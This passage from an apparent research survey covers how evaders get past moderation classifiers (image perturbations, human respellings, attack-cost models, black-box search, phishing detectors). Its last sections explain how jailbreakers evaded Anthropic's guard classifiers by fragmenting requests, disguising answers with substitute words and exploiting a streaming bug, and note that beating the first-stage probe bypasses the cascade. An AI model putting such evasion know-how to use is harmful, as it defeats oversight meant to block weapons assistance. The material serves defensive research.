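Classifiers built for moderation might behave differently from those that label everyday photographs. For *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 photographs and AI-generated pictures, labelled each as safe or as belonging to one of eleven unsafe categories, and tested eight classifiers on them. Five were conventional image classifiers, and the other three used vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words.

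The researchers attacked seven of the eight models with a budget of 0.01, leaving out GPT-4V because they had no access to its gradients. When the researchers added random noise within that budget, the conventional classifiers still labelled at least 99.9% of photographs correctly. A many-step optimized attack with the same budget cut that to between 0% and 0.2%. Accuracy was higher for the two vision-language models they attacked, at 71.2% for LLaVA and 47.2% for InstructBLIP.

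Neither the optimized attack nor the random-noise test can help a platform choose among the five conventional classifiers, because all five score practically zero on the first and practically 100% on the second. Noise within 0.01 is also much fainter than what evaders add, and fainter than the random noise that got images past commercial services in the tests by Alecci and colleagues. A score near zero doesn't mean that simple edits always work, since Yahoo's detector missed every optimized image made against it but still caught many of the altered adverts from Tieba and Weibo.

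As is common practice, Qu and colleagues attacked only images that a classifier had already labelled correctly, so the robustness score leaves out unsafe images that get through unaltered. LLaVA resisted the optimized attack best, but on unaltered sexual photographs it scored 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion scored 0.83 on the same photographs but had no resistance to the attack.

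A small case study tested image changes that no pixel budget covers. The researchers took 17 unsafe photographs that three conventional classifiers had recognized and made 153 variations, either giving the picture a painted look or laying it out as a grid. The classifiers generally recognized fewer variations as the painted look grew stronger or the grid grew larger. The study is too small to give reliable rates, but it found a weakness that the noise tests could not have revealed.

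### Spellings from algorithms and spellings from people

*Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested whether three academic attacks produce the sort of text people write. TextBugger imitates typing errors, for instance by swapping letters, VIPER adds accents, and DeepWordBug substitutes look-alike characters. The researchers used each attack to generate every respelling it could of more than 3,000 offensive words, then searched for those respellings in 34 million comments on news sites.

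They compared these attacks with their own method, ANTHRO, which collects spellings from 18 million texts instead of inventing them. It does this by grouping words that sound alike and differ by only a few characters.

| Source of spellings | Spellings produced | Found in news comments | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 152,000 | 11,000 | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 19,000 | 25 | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 19,000 | 51 | 0.27% |
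| ANTHRO (human spellings) | 29,000 | 16,000 | 55.7% |

The shares make TextBugger look less realistic than it is. It produced so many spellings that 11,000 of them matched real comments, about two-thirds as many as ANTHRO. A classifier that handled everything TextBugger generates would therefore handle many spellings that people use, along with many that they don't. The same isn't true of VIPER and DeepWordBug, because almost nothing they produce appears in the comments.

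The researchers also checked how many of each attack method's respellings of five common insults had been used on Reddit by at least 50 different people. That threshold was met by 82.4% of ANTHRO's respellings, 51.6% of TextBugger's, one of VIPER's 31 and none of DeepWordBug's 31.

ANTHRO had an advantage because some of its source texts were also news comments. A match also doesn't prove that anyone was disguising a word. TextBugger can respell "dumb" as "dub", which is an ordinary word, and ANTHRO sometimes groups different words that sound alike. All the counts give the same weight to a spelling that one person used once as to one that thousands of people use every day.

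Le and colleagues then attacked BERT and RoBERTa, two language models they had trained to recognize toxic comments, hate speech and bullying. They measured how often each attack got a text past the classifier that had originally flagged it, and repeated the test with three kinds of normalization. The table gives RoBERTa's averages across the three tasks.

| Attack | No normalization | Accents removed | Look-alike characters also replaced | Spelling also corrected |
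|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 100% | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug | 44% | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| TextBugger | 79% | 79% | 81% | 64% |
| ANTHRO (human spellings) | 85% | 85% | 87% | 84% |

Removing accents, a trivial step for a developer, cut VIPER's success from nearly 100% to between 5% and 17%, depending on the task. Human spellings still succeeded between 77% and 94% of the time. Spelling correction reduced TextBugger's success but barely affected human spellings. Correction programs are usually built to handle common mistakes or a limited number of wrong letters, while people also stretch words out, break them up with hyphens and change their capitals.

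A benchmark made with VIPER would also have greatly overstated the difference between the two models. BERT removes accents by default, so VIPER succeeded against it only 7% of the time on average, over 90 points less than against RoBERTa. Human spellings succeeded 75% of the time against BERT and 85% against RoBERTa, a gap of about 10 points. BERT was more robust in both tests, but a developer who relied on VIPER would think that using BERT almost solved the problem.

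In side-by-side comparisons, people judged that ANTHRO's altered texts kept the original meaning better than TextBugger's and looked more like a person had written them.

### A limit on attackers is different from a forecast

ANTHRO's spellings come from people, but for each important word an algorithm picked the spelling that lowered the classifier's score most. Its success rate therefore shows what someone could achieve with the best available human spellings, rather than what people usually achieve.

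Le and colleagues' tests of Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxic comments, show how much this matters. Perspective recognized 95% of toxic texts before any alteration. It recognized 90% when the researchers respelled a quarter of each text with human spellings picked at random, and 82% when they respelled half. When an algorithm chose the spellings, drawing on TextBugger's as well as human ones, Perspective recognized only 12%. (The researchers call the measure precision, but as every text in the test was toxic, it is presumably the share that the service recognized.)

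The evasion rate on these texts was 18% with randomly chosen spellings and 88% with spellings found by a search. As a forecast, 88% is nearly five times too high if evaders choose spellings carelessly, but 18% could be much too low if they keep trying until a post gets through. A platform would need to know how evaders choose spellings to tell which figure is closer.

Researchers who test the worst case don't set out to make that forecast. They want a limit that holds however cleverly an attacker chooses. Let $S$ be the set of edits open to an evader and $\Delta$ the set that a benchmark allows. Write $E(S)$ for the share of banned items that at least one edit in $S$ would get past the classifier, and $E(\Delta)$ for the same share with edits in $\Delta$. If every edit in $S$ is also in $\Delta$, then

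$$\text{field evasion rate} \;\le\; E(S) \;\le\; E(\Delta)$$

An evader who makes only the edits that the benchmark allows can't do better than the worst-case result, $E(\Delta)$, even with perfect knowledge of the classifier. A forecast from past behaviour can't guarantee such a limit, because evaders change their methods when a platform blocks the old ones, as Instagram users did with their hashtags. That guarantee is a strong reason to use worst-case testing wherever a single failure would do great harm.

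However, the inequality depends on $S$ lying inside $\Delta$. With a budget of 8/255, $\Delta$ contains faint noise but excludes nearly all rotation, cropping, mirroring and visible blur. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) likewise explains that better worst-case robustness provably improves robustness to random noise, but not necessarily to changes that the budget measures badly.

AutoAttack also finds only some of the changes that would succeed, so it underestimates $E(\Delta)$. Other methods can prove an upper limit on evasion, but Croce and colleagues say these limits often make classifiers look far weaker than they are. They also describe robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good result on RobustBench doesn't guarantee safety in real use. RobustBench scores still serve their main purpose of showing which hardening methods work against a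 fixed attack. They are a poor basis for choosing a moderation classifier, since most recorded edits fall outside $\Delta$.

### Benchmarks built from observed edits

One remedy is to put the edits that people make into the benchmark. Ye, Le and Lee (2023) did this for toxic comments in *NoisyHate*. They used a BERT classifier to find the word that mattered most in each comment, then replaced it with a variant spelling written by people, taken from the ANTHRO collection. Paid reviewers rejected replacements that looked unnatural or were hard to understand, which left 1,339 sentences.

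With all three classifiers set to a threshold of 0.5, Perspective recognized 81.4% of the original sentences and 67.2% after one word in each was respelled, so its evasion rate rose from 18.6% to 32.8%. It did worst of the three on the original sentences and best on the respelled ones. A version of RoBERTa did best on the originals, at 91.5%, but worst on the respelled sentences, below BERT's 55.7%. This complete reversal in ranking suggests that accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to how well a classifier handles respelling. This differs from the pattern for blurred and noisy photographs.

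Three classifiers are too few to establish a rule. The test also favoured Perspective, because the researchers altered the words that BERT relied on most, which were probably more important to BERT and the closely related RoBERTa than to Perspective. The test set contains no harmless sentences, so it can't show whether a classifier did well by flagging too much.

NoisyHate also tests normalization with four spelling correctors, which restored between 58% and 76% of the altered words. Google's was the best overall but restored only 32% of words containing special characters, whereas pyspellchecker, a simple free program, restored 81% of them. The best corrector for a platform therefore depends on which kinds of respelling its users use most.

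The benchmark can't show how common each kind of example is in the field, because Ye and colleagues deliberately included more of the rarer kinds to make the set varied. Its evasion rates would need reweighting before they could be used as a forecast, as the error rates for text inside pictures did.

Other benchmarks draw on observed behaviour. Facebook's 2021 Image Similarity Challenge asked entrants to match edited pictures to their originals. The edits were meant to resemble those on social media. HateCheck tests hate-speech classifiers on one feature at a time, including several kinds of respelling, with short sentences written by researchers. Both are closer to the field data than benchmarks that use a pixel budget, since cropping, overlays and respelling are all common in the field. This is a good reason to expect them to predict field evasion better, but confirming it would require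 comparing their results with field evasion rates.

Deployed systems also change after a benchmark appears. Ye and colleagues resubmitted four sentences from earlier papers in which alterations had lowered Perspective's toxicity scores to between 0.07 and 0.27. In 2022 the same sentences scored between 0.55 and 0.88, so a threshold of 0.5 would have caught them all. Four sentences are too few to judge the whole service, but anyone who relied on the published scores would have expected all four to get through.

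Some evidence suggests that training a classifier on altered spellings collected from one source helps it resist those from another. Le and colleagues trained BERT on spellings from news comments and attacked it with spellings from a separate collection of texts. The training reduced the attack's success rate from 71–82% to 30–41%. They also built a classifier that uses only the sound of words, against which human spellings succeeded 2–15% of the time. When the attacker could also use TextBugger's typing errors, the success rate against this classifier rose to 86% on toxic comments and 92% on bullying. The classifier would have appeared to be the best defence on a benchmark made only of human spellings that sound like the original.

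## Why optimized attacks are rare in the records

In the tests on Perspective, spellings chosen by an algorithm got nearly five times as many toxic texts through as randomly chosen ones. Evaders could therefore gain from optimized attacks, but no field study has confirmed their use, and the search of the Tieba and Weibo adverts found no invisible alterations.

Evaders may not need optimization because easier methods work well enough for the effort they take. If so, a platform can focus its work elsewhere until that changes. Alternatively, optimized attacks may succeed without leaving a record, so the platform may already be missing them.

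### What each success costs

An evader can compare two methods by what each success costs. Let $F$ be the cost of setting a method up, $N$ the number of successes wanted, $c$ the cost of one try, $s$ the chance that a try gets through, and $b$ the loss when the platform blocks a try, such as part of the price of a new account. One try costs $c$ plus an average loss of $b(1-s)$, and one success takes $1/s$ tries on average. The cost per success is therefore

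$$\frac{F}{N} + \frac{c + b(1-s)}{s}$$

The following figures are invented. Each blocked try costs 0.5 with either method. A trivial edit needs no set-up, costs 0.01 per try and gets through 20% of the time, so each success costs an average of (0.01 + 0.8 × 0.5)/0.2 = 2.05. An optimized attack costs 5,000 to set up and 0.05 per try, and gets through 90% of the time. Each success costs an average of about 0.11 plus a share of the set-up cost, so the optimized attack is cheaper only for someone who wants more than about 2,580 successes.

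The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Trivial edit, cost per success | Optimized attack, cost per success after set-up | Successes needed to recover the set-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 0.11 | about 2,580 |
| Set-up costs 50 | 2.05 | 0.11 | about 26 |
| Trivial edit works 0.1% of the time | 509.50 | 0.11 | about 10 |
| A blocked try costs 20 | 80.05 | 2.28 | about 65 |
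| Trivial edit works 0.1% of the time and a blocked try costs 20 | 19,990 | 2.28 | 1 |

In the last row, optimization is worthwhile even for someone who wants a single success and bears the full set-up cost of 5,000. Evaders therefore have a strong reason to optimize when a classifier stops nearly all simple edits and the service punishes every failure heavily.

The formula assumes the defence stays the same, which favours the optimized attack. In a 2022 exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, bet that his company would block most published attacks within a few hours if anyone used them at scale. The attacker would then have to rewrite the tool. If Berlin is right, $N$ counts only the successes before the block, and the attacker incurs $F$ again after it. His bet is a vendor's opinion of its own product, but phishing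 campaigns are short anyway. One earlier study found a median duration of under 21 hours.

### Defences that optimization doesn't touch

A content classifier is often only one of several obstacles. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe four layers in Facebook's defence against spam. The first looks for automated activity and stops anyone from testing the system repeatedly in a short time. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts and other illegitimate access. The third looks for unusual behaviour, such as acting too fast or contacting people in odd patterns. Only the fourth contains the classifiers for nudity, hate speech and other content that most researchers try to evade.

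A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower posting limit. The system may also respond to the same post differently each time. All of this makes it harder for spammers to learn from failed attempts.

The other layers also limit how much a better disguise can help. Suppose the first three layers let through one spam post in four, and a trivial edit gets 80% of those past the classifier. The overall success rate is 20%, as in the invented example. A perfect optimized attack would raise it only to 25%. Each success would then cost 1.70 after set-up, a saving of 0.35, so the spammer would need about 14,300 successes to recover the set-up cost of 5,000.

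Optimizing an attack is most worthwhile at large scale, but the first three layers are designed to catch large-scale posting. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, if those layers work, most violations that reach the content classifiers are small in scale and come from real users. Someone who wants to post one banned picture has little reason to spend 5,000 on it. The description gives no pass rates for any layer, so it supports this reasoning but doesn't show how large the effect is.

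Lack of skill is a less convincing explanation, at least for professional spammers. Stein, Chen and Mangla's *Facebook Immune System*, an early account of the company's defences, described the attackers as well funded, with skilled full-time staff and access to networks of hijacked computers. Such groups could probably have built optimized attacks if they had thought it worthwhile.

### The price of people's time

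Researchers usually measure the resources an attack needs by counting its queries. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that only three gave a cost in dollars, and they add in their slides that none counted human effort.

In a 2021 evasion contest, contestants received ten phishing pages and had to get each one past seven detectors without changing how it looked. They could submit as many versions as they liked over 42 days, and the detectors returned a score each time. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organizers ranked them by how few queries they had used.

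| Final place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (two people) | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3rd (one person) | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The winners used the fewest queries, but the person who came third finished a month before them. If everyone worked from the first day, the winners worked 84 person-days and the third-placed contestant worked 12. The winners therefore put in 72 extra days to save 288 queries, or a quarter of a day per query. Nobody recorded the hours, and the winners may have started late. Even if they did nothing before day 31, each query they saved took about 20 minutes of extra work, assuming eight-hour days. The fourth team probably automated its queries, so its attack may have needed the least human effort.

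The winners, two data scientists from the security company Kaspersky, wrote that they first considered training substitute models on the detectors' outputs. They dropped the idea because it needed too many queries to beat the leading score, and relied on what they knew about phishing instead. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt parts of this account because the timing doesn't quite fit the contest's records, but they agree that the winning method came from expertise.

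Kaspersky did compute gradients in another part of the same contest, which involved disguising malicious files. Its team trained a neural network, calculated file changes that would lower the network's score, and found that the altered files also fooled other models the team had trained. But five of the contest's six detectors still caught them, and the sixth was a poor one that almost any change could confuse. The team switched to methods based on its knowledge of file formats, and concluded that simple heuristics had won the contest.

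Simple methods also needed few queries. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021), from the company that built the phishing detectors, reports that most contestants needed an average of five to eight queries per successful evasion. The next year, the organizers stopped counting and limiting queries. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports 78,214 requests to the phishing detectors and says that overall traffic rose by orders of magnitude, partly because of a new face-recognition task with 891,640 requests. Contestants apparently limit their queries only when they have a reason to. People evading a platform's classifier have one, because each failed try can lead to the loss of an account.

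### Searching without losing accounts

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, put a price on those failures. They considered attackers who can see only whether an item was flagged, and gave the cost of a search as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

$Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, and $c_0$ is the small basic cost of each. $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number of queries the classifier flags, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger cost of having one flagged. An estimate based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter puts the cost of a flagged query at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of an ordinary one. For example, a Facebook user could upload 1,000 photos to an album, but seven violations brought a one-day ban on posting.

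Search methods designed to use few queries still get many of them flagged, because they test points on both sides of the boundary between flagged and unflagged. Against a standard photograph classifier, five published methods had between 50% and 84% of their queries flagged. The one that needed the fewest queries used a median of 328 to find a small enough change, and 244 of those were flagged.

The researchers redesigned the methods to make fewer flagged queries and more harmless ones, then tried the best version on a commercial detector of explicit images, using 200 photographs that another classifier had labelled explicit. For a typical image, the original method needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and the redesigned one needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. If an attacker lost each account after seven violations, disguising one image would use up about 25 accounts with the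 original method and 12 with the redesigned one. The changes to the images were also noticeable, about four times as large as RobustBench's main budget for small images.

The trivial edit in the invented example gets through one time in five, so each success involves four blocked tries on average. Its success rate would have to fall to 1.25%, or 79 blocked tries per success, before simple edits lost as many accounts as the best of these searches. The comparison favors simple edits by assuming that each try is independent of the last. It also favors the search, because the commercial service didn't punish flagged queries, while a real platform might have banned the attacker partway through.

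Cutting flagged queries further can make the rest of the search impractical. Some of the redesigned methods made 350 to 1,400 times as many total queries as the originals. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticizes this approach for not counting ordinary queries, which can run into the millions for every hundred flagged. An attacker who sent millions of pictures to Facebook would have to get past its checks for automation.

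An attacker can avoid flagged queries by computing the change against a substitute model, but the change then works less often on the real target. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites a study in which such attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 100% when the attacker had the target itself. Training the substitute on the target's answers would probably make it a better match, but Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this again means submitting banned items and having them flagged.

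### When cheap edits are enough

In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) calculated the least effort needed to evade a phishing detector. They trained four kinds of classifier on 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features such as the form of its links or the age of its web address. They scored each change to a site by effort, with one point for a change that a phisher could make within a day and four for one that would take weeks. For 300 phishing sites that all four classifiers had caught, an algorithm found the lowest-scoring set of changes that would get each site through.

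The median cost of evasion was two units for every classifier, although their accuracy on unaltered sites ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%. For each classifier, three features accounted for 82% to 96% of the changes. A more accurate classifier wasn't harder for phishers to evade, because it still relied on features that they could change in a day.

Removing most of the cheap features didn't help either. The researchers tried eight features that mainly described a site's infrastructure, such as its traffic and the age of its address. One cheap feature remained, and the median cost was still two units. No sites became impossible to disguise until the researchers also assumed that phishers could not make the infrastructure look fully legitimate. Even then, only 17% to 19% of sites did, and one of the four classifiers showed no improvement.

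An algorithm found these evasions, so a phisher who had to guess would sometimes make changes that didn't work. But limiting the attacker to 50 queries and a simple search raised the share of phishing sites that couldn't evade detection within a two-unit budget by at most eight percentage points. The study is a simulation on an old dataset that lacks many of the signals modern detectors use, and it didn't check whether the altered sites would still fool visitors, so its exact figures are unlikely to apply to current products. But it shows how a detector can be highly accurate and still leave phishers no need for sophisticated attacks.

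Raff and colleagues examined eight documented cases that others had described as real-world attacks on machine learning, most of them from a public list kept by the research organization MITRE. Academics or security researchers carried out most of the attacks. The clearest case of crime for profit was a fraud against a Chinese tax office, in which criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to impersonate real people, pass face-recognition checks and obtain $77 million. The published description doesn't mention any optimization against the classifier's score.

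In one case, researchers found that an email filter from the security company Proofpoint added information about its decisions to emails. They used this information to build a copy of the filter, then made messages that evaded both the copy and the real filter. Without the leak, an attacker would normally have to get this information by sending queries that are flagged. But Raff and colleagues note that the attack did not affect other parts of the email defence. They expect optimized attacks to matter most where attackers can obtain the model itself, by stealing it or because the company installs it on customers' computers.

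### How AI could change the costs

Berlin argued that the main expense in an optimized attack is engineering a tool that can produce many varied attacks without a common mark that defenders could easily find, rather than the calculation itself. AI agents now write and test software, so they could take over much of that work. In the invented example, cutting the set-up cost from 5,000 to 50 lowers the number of successes needed from about 2,580 to about 26. Optimization would then make sense for a small fraud as well as a huge one. An agent could also rebuild the tool faster after a defender blocked it.

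Cheaper labour would help some attacks more than others. An agent that searches by querying the platform would still lose accounts. At 0.5 per blocked try, the 79 flagged queries in the commercial test would cost 39.50 per image even if the agent's work were free, about 19 times as much as the trivial edit. Cheaper labour would help more with attacks computed against a substitute model, since most of their cost is engineering. Agents could also make simple edits more cheaply, but even if each try cost nothing, the trivial edit's cost per success would fall only from 2.05 to 2.00.

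The size of the effect is uncertain, because attack costs are rarely expressed in money. Allagan and colleagues used abstract units and left the conversion to real budgets as an open problem. Researchers have searched adverts, phishing pages and emails for optimized attacks, but those records date from 2018 to 2024, so they can't show whether agents have made such attacks much cheaper since then.

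Optimized attacks could become more common if they get easier to carry out or if defences improve. Raff and colleagues expect that if a company keeps improving its ordinary security and its models' accuracy, an optimized attack will eventually become the easiest way in. In the formula, this happens when the trivial edit's success rate falls.

### Successes that leave no record

The cost argument gives a reason to expect few optimized attacks, but their rarity in the records doesn't confirm it, because methods that fail often are overrepresented there. The trivial edit in the example produces four blocked tries for each success, while the optimized attack produces about 0.11. If each method accounted for half of all successes, the optimized attack would make up less than 3% of the blocked tries. An attack computed against a substitute model can leave even fewer, because the attacker searches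 on that model and may send the platform only the finished item.

The evaders with the most to gain from optimization may also be the hardest to find. They want many successes and lose a lot when the platform blocks them. A queue of uncertain cases, like the one that held the 9,000 phishing pages, would probably miss them too.

Reports from people are less biased in this way because they depend on whether someone recognizes the content, not on the classifier's score. Suppose people recognize 51% of optimized pages (the rate for ordinary pages in the American experiment) and 63% of other evasive pages (the rate for evasive pages in that experiment), and each method again accounts for half of the successes. Optimized pages would then make up about 45% of the reports. If such pages were common, the employees' reports from the five companies should therefore have included some. The closest thing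 the researchers found was the slight colour shift, which was the same on every page that had it.

This is reasonable evidence that optimized attacks were not a major part of the email problem at those companies in 2024. It is weaker evidence that there were none, because an optimized change to an email's wording or code might look like ordinary clutter. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that forensic methods might eventually help show how an evasive item was made.

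Attackers can also optimize without gradients, so records that show no gradient-based attacks may still include optimized ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker whose algorithm tries random changes and keeps the one that lowers the score most each time. The finished items could look much like those of someone who tries simple edits by hand and keeps what works.

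### What random audits could find

A platform can look for attacks it missed by having experts label a random sample of the content its classifier passed. Experts can recognize optimized attacks because the altered item still looks banned to a person. Raff and colleagues recommend such audits for any deployed classifier, and note that the results set an upper limit on how common attacks can be. By the rule of three, if a random sample of 3,000 items contains no attacks, attacks probably make up no more than 0.1% of what passes.

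A platform needs a much larger sample to find out how evaders got through. If one in 1,000 items that pass the classifier contains banned content, a sample of 3,000 will include only about three such items. To show that optimized attacks make up less than 1% of successful evasions, the platform would need about 300 successful evasions, none of them optimized attacks, which means labelling about 300,000 items. It could label fewer by sampling more heavily from risky accounts, as long as it corrected for this when calculating rates.

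Even a simple ceiling can help a platform decide whether to harden its classifier. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary classifier that every attack defeats with a hardened one that is less accurate but makes no more errors on attacks than on other items. If all errors cost the same, hardening pays only when

$$p > \frac{z}{A}$$

where $p$ is the share of items that are attacks, $A$ is the ordinary classifier's accuracy and $z$ is the accuracy lost by hardening. With an accuracy of 95% and a loss of one percentage point, attacks would have to make up more than about 1.05% of items. A random audit of 300 items from all traffic that found no attacks would put the ceiling just below that.

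Hardening becomes worthwhile at a lower attack rate when attacks do more harm than ordinary mistakes. If missing an attack does 100 times as much harm as any other error, then under the same model hardening is worthwhile once attacks exceed about 0.011% of items. An audit would need to find no attacks in roughly 28,000 items to rule out a rate that high. For the most harmful content, a platform may find it easier to assume that some attackers optimize than to prove that none do.

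Because the platform has the classifier, it can test whether an evasion found in an audit was optimized, which outsiders can't do. If it also has the original image, it can make thousands of random changes of the same size and count how many lower the score as much as the evader's change did. In the four-pixel example, one change in sixteen got the image past the classifier. With thousands of pixels, noise that lowers the score far more than any random noise of the same strength almost certainly came from a calculation. Platforms often won't have the original, but some evaders post many versions of it, like the Tieba campaign that posted 1,238 edits of a single picture.

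## Classifiers that guard language models

Companies that run language models assume that some people will work hard to get past their classifiers, at least where an answer could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guard classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version. Both teams work for Anthropic and were testing its product, although they paid outsiders to attack it.

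Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, and guard classifiers add checks outside the model. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to answer despite its safeguards. The 2025 design checks both inputs and outputs, so an evader has to get a request past the input classifier, get the model to comply, and get the answer past the output classifier.

Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of their hired attackers' prompts to measure what each check adds. About 16% succeeded against a model with no refusal training and 14% against the ordinary model. Adding an input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The 16% is probably so low because attackers had often reworded the question so much that even the model with no refusal training gave little of the harmful detail.

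### Training on examples written by models

Sharma and colleagues had language models write the training data instead of collecting real examples for reviewers to label. They started with a constitution, a plain-language list of what to allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with buying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers for each category. If a new threat appears, developers can change the list and generate new examples.

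The researchers also translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. They used another model to generate new attacks for training, and harmless requests from contractors helped limit false alarms.

Training on altered examples prepares a classifier for alterations that its developers thought of, so the researchers also tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used alterations absent from the training data. The model refused 14% of these attempts without classifiers and more than 95% with classifiers. The unfamiliar alterations made this test harder than Wang and colleagues' homophone test, but the researchers chose all the attempts in advance, so no attacker could adjust one after a refusal.

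Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of alteration all improved detection.

### Stopping an answer partway

A chatbot displays its answer word by word, so an output classifier can't wait for the end. Sharma and colleagues' classifier produces a new score after every token (a word or part of a word). The score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold. The user keeps whatever has already appeared. An error in the first tests let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one apparently complete jailbreak depended on this error.

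Training such a classifier is awkward because each label describes a whole exchange. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, the shared opening is labelled "harmful" in one example and "harmless" in the other, so ordinary training pushes its score towards 50%.

For the cheapest check in the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving each token a different weight in the training loss:

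$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{z_s/\tau}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the raw score at token $t$, with positive values meaning harmful, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the weighting favours high scores. With $\tau = 1$, the value they used, raw scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three points in a harmful answer get weights of about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. Training therefore barely penalizes the classifier for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless answer, the same formula puts most of the penalty on the most confident false alarm, which makes sense because a single false alarm ends the answer.

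They also averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not stop an answer. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, which still counts as harmless.

### Checking the answer against the question

Further tests of the earlier design exposed two weaknesses. Some attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and scattered them through a longer text, and the model put the pieces back together. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example with substitute words, so that an output classifier that checked the answer without the question had little to flag.

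Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with its prompt. Substitute words are easier to recognize when the classifier also has the text that introduced them.

Disguise has a drawback here, as code words do on social media. Two attacks of this kind made the model itself less accurate, lowering Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. A user without expertise might not notice the errors. The gap between the two scores suggests that a better disguise could reduce accuracy less.

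### Cheap checks before costly ones

Running a large classifier on every exchange is expensive, so the 2026 system uses a cascade. A cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a costly one. If the cheap check costs $c_1$, the costly one $c_2$, and a share $e$ of exchanges goes on to the costly check, the average cost per exchange is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In the first cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and sent it about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier's compute per input is $c_2 = 1$, the cascade's average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43.

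The final version replaced the first-stage classifier with a probe, a linear classifier like the one in the four-pixel example. Its inputs are the numbers that the guarded model computes internally while writing its answer. The model has to compute those numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimated about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, so the average computation fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the first cascade's.

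A flag from the low-compute probe doesn't block the user, so developers can set a low threshold and tolerate many false positives. But an exchange that the probe doesn't flag never reaches the higher-compute check, so an evader who can beat the probe doesn't need to beat anything else in the cascade.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe alone let through about 1.4% of harmful answers, nearly matching the more compute-intensive classifier. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the probe's score with the classifier's. This worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe's errors overlapped less with the classifiers' errors. By contrast, the four image detectors tested on the Tieba and Weibo adverts tended to miss the same pictures.

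Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. The recorded exchanges can't confirm this, because nobody had designed the attacks in them to beat a probe, which reads those activations.

### Fewer refusals, lower costs and uncertain gains

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one method got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons-related questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak is a method that works on nearly all the questions in a subject, but the table gives the number of methods that got answers to all eight.

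| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Methods that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

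The vulnerability rate fell from 1.9 to 0.5 per 100,000 queries, but the counts are small. If the oldest and newest systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the newest would occur by chance about 15% of the time. For the exchange classifier, the figure is about 25%. The systems also guarded different models, and the bounty terms and questions changed partway through.

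Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, but experts working outside the programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The reduction in added computation is much clearer. Anthropic says the final version adds about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the version that Sharma and colleagues proposed for deployment in 2025.

Refusals fell by less than the 87% Anthropic reports (from 0.38% to 0.05%). In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, they fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Anthropic's starting figure of 0.38% represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase wasn't statistically significant, and it came from a classifier for chemical weapons alone.

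### How guarding a model differs from moderating a platform

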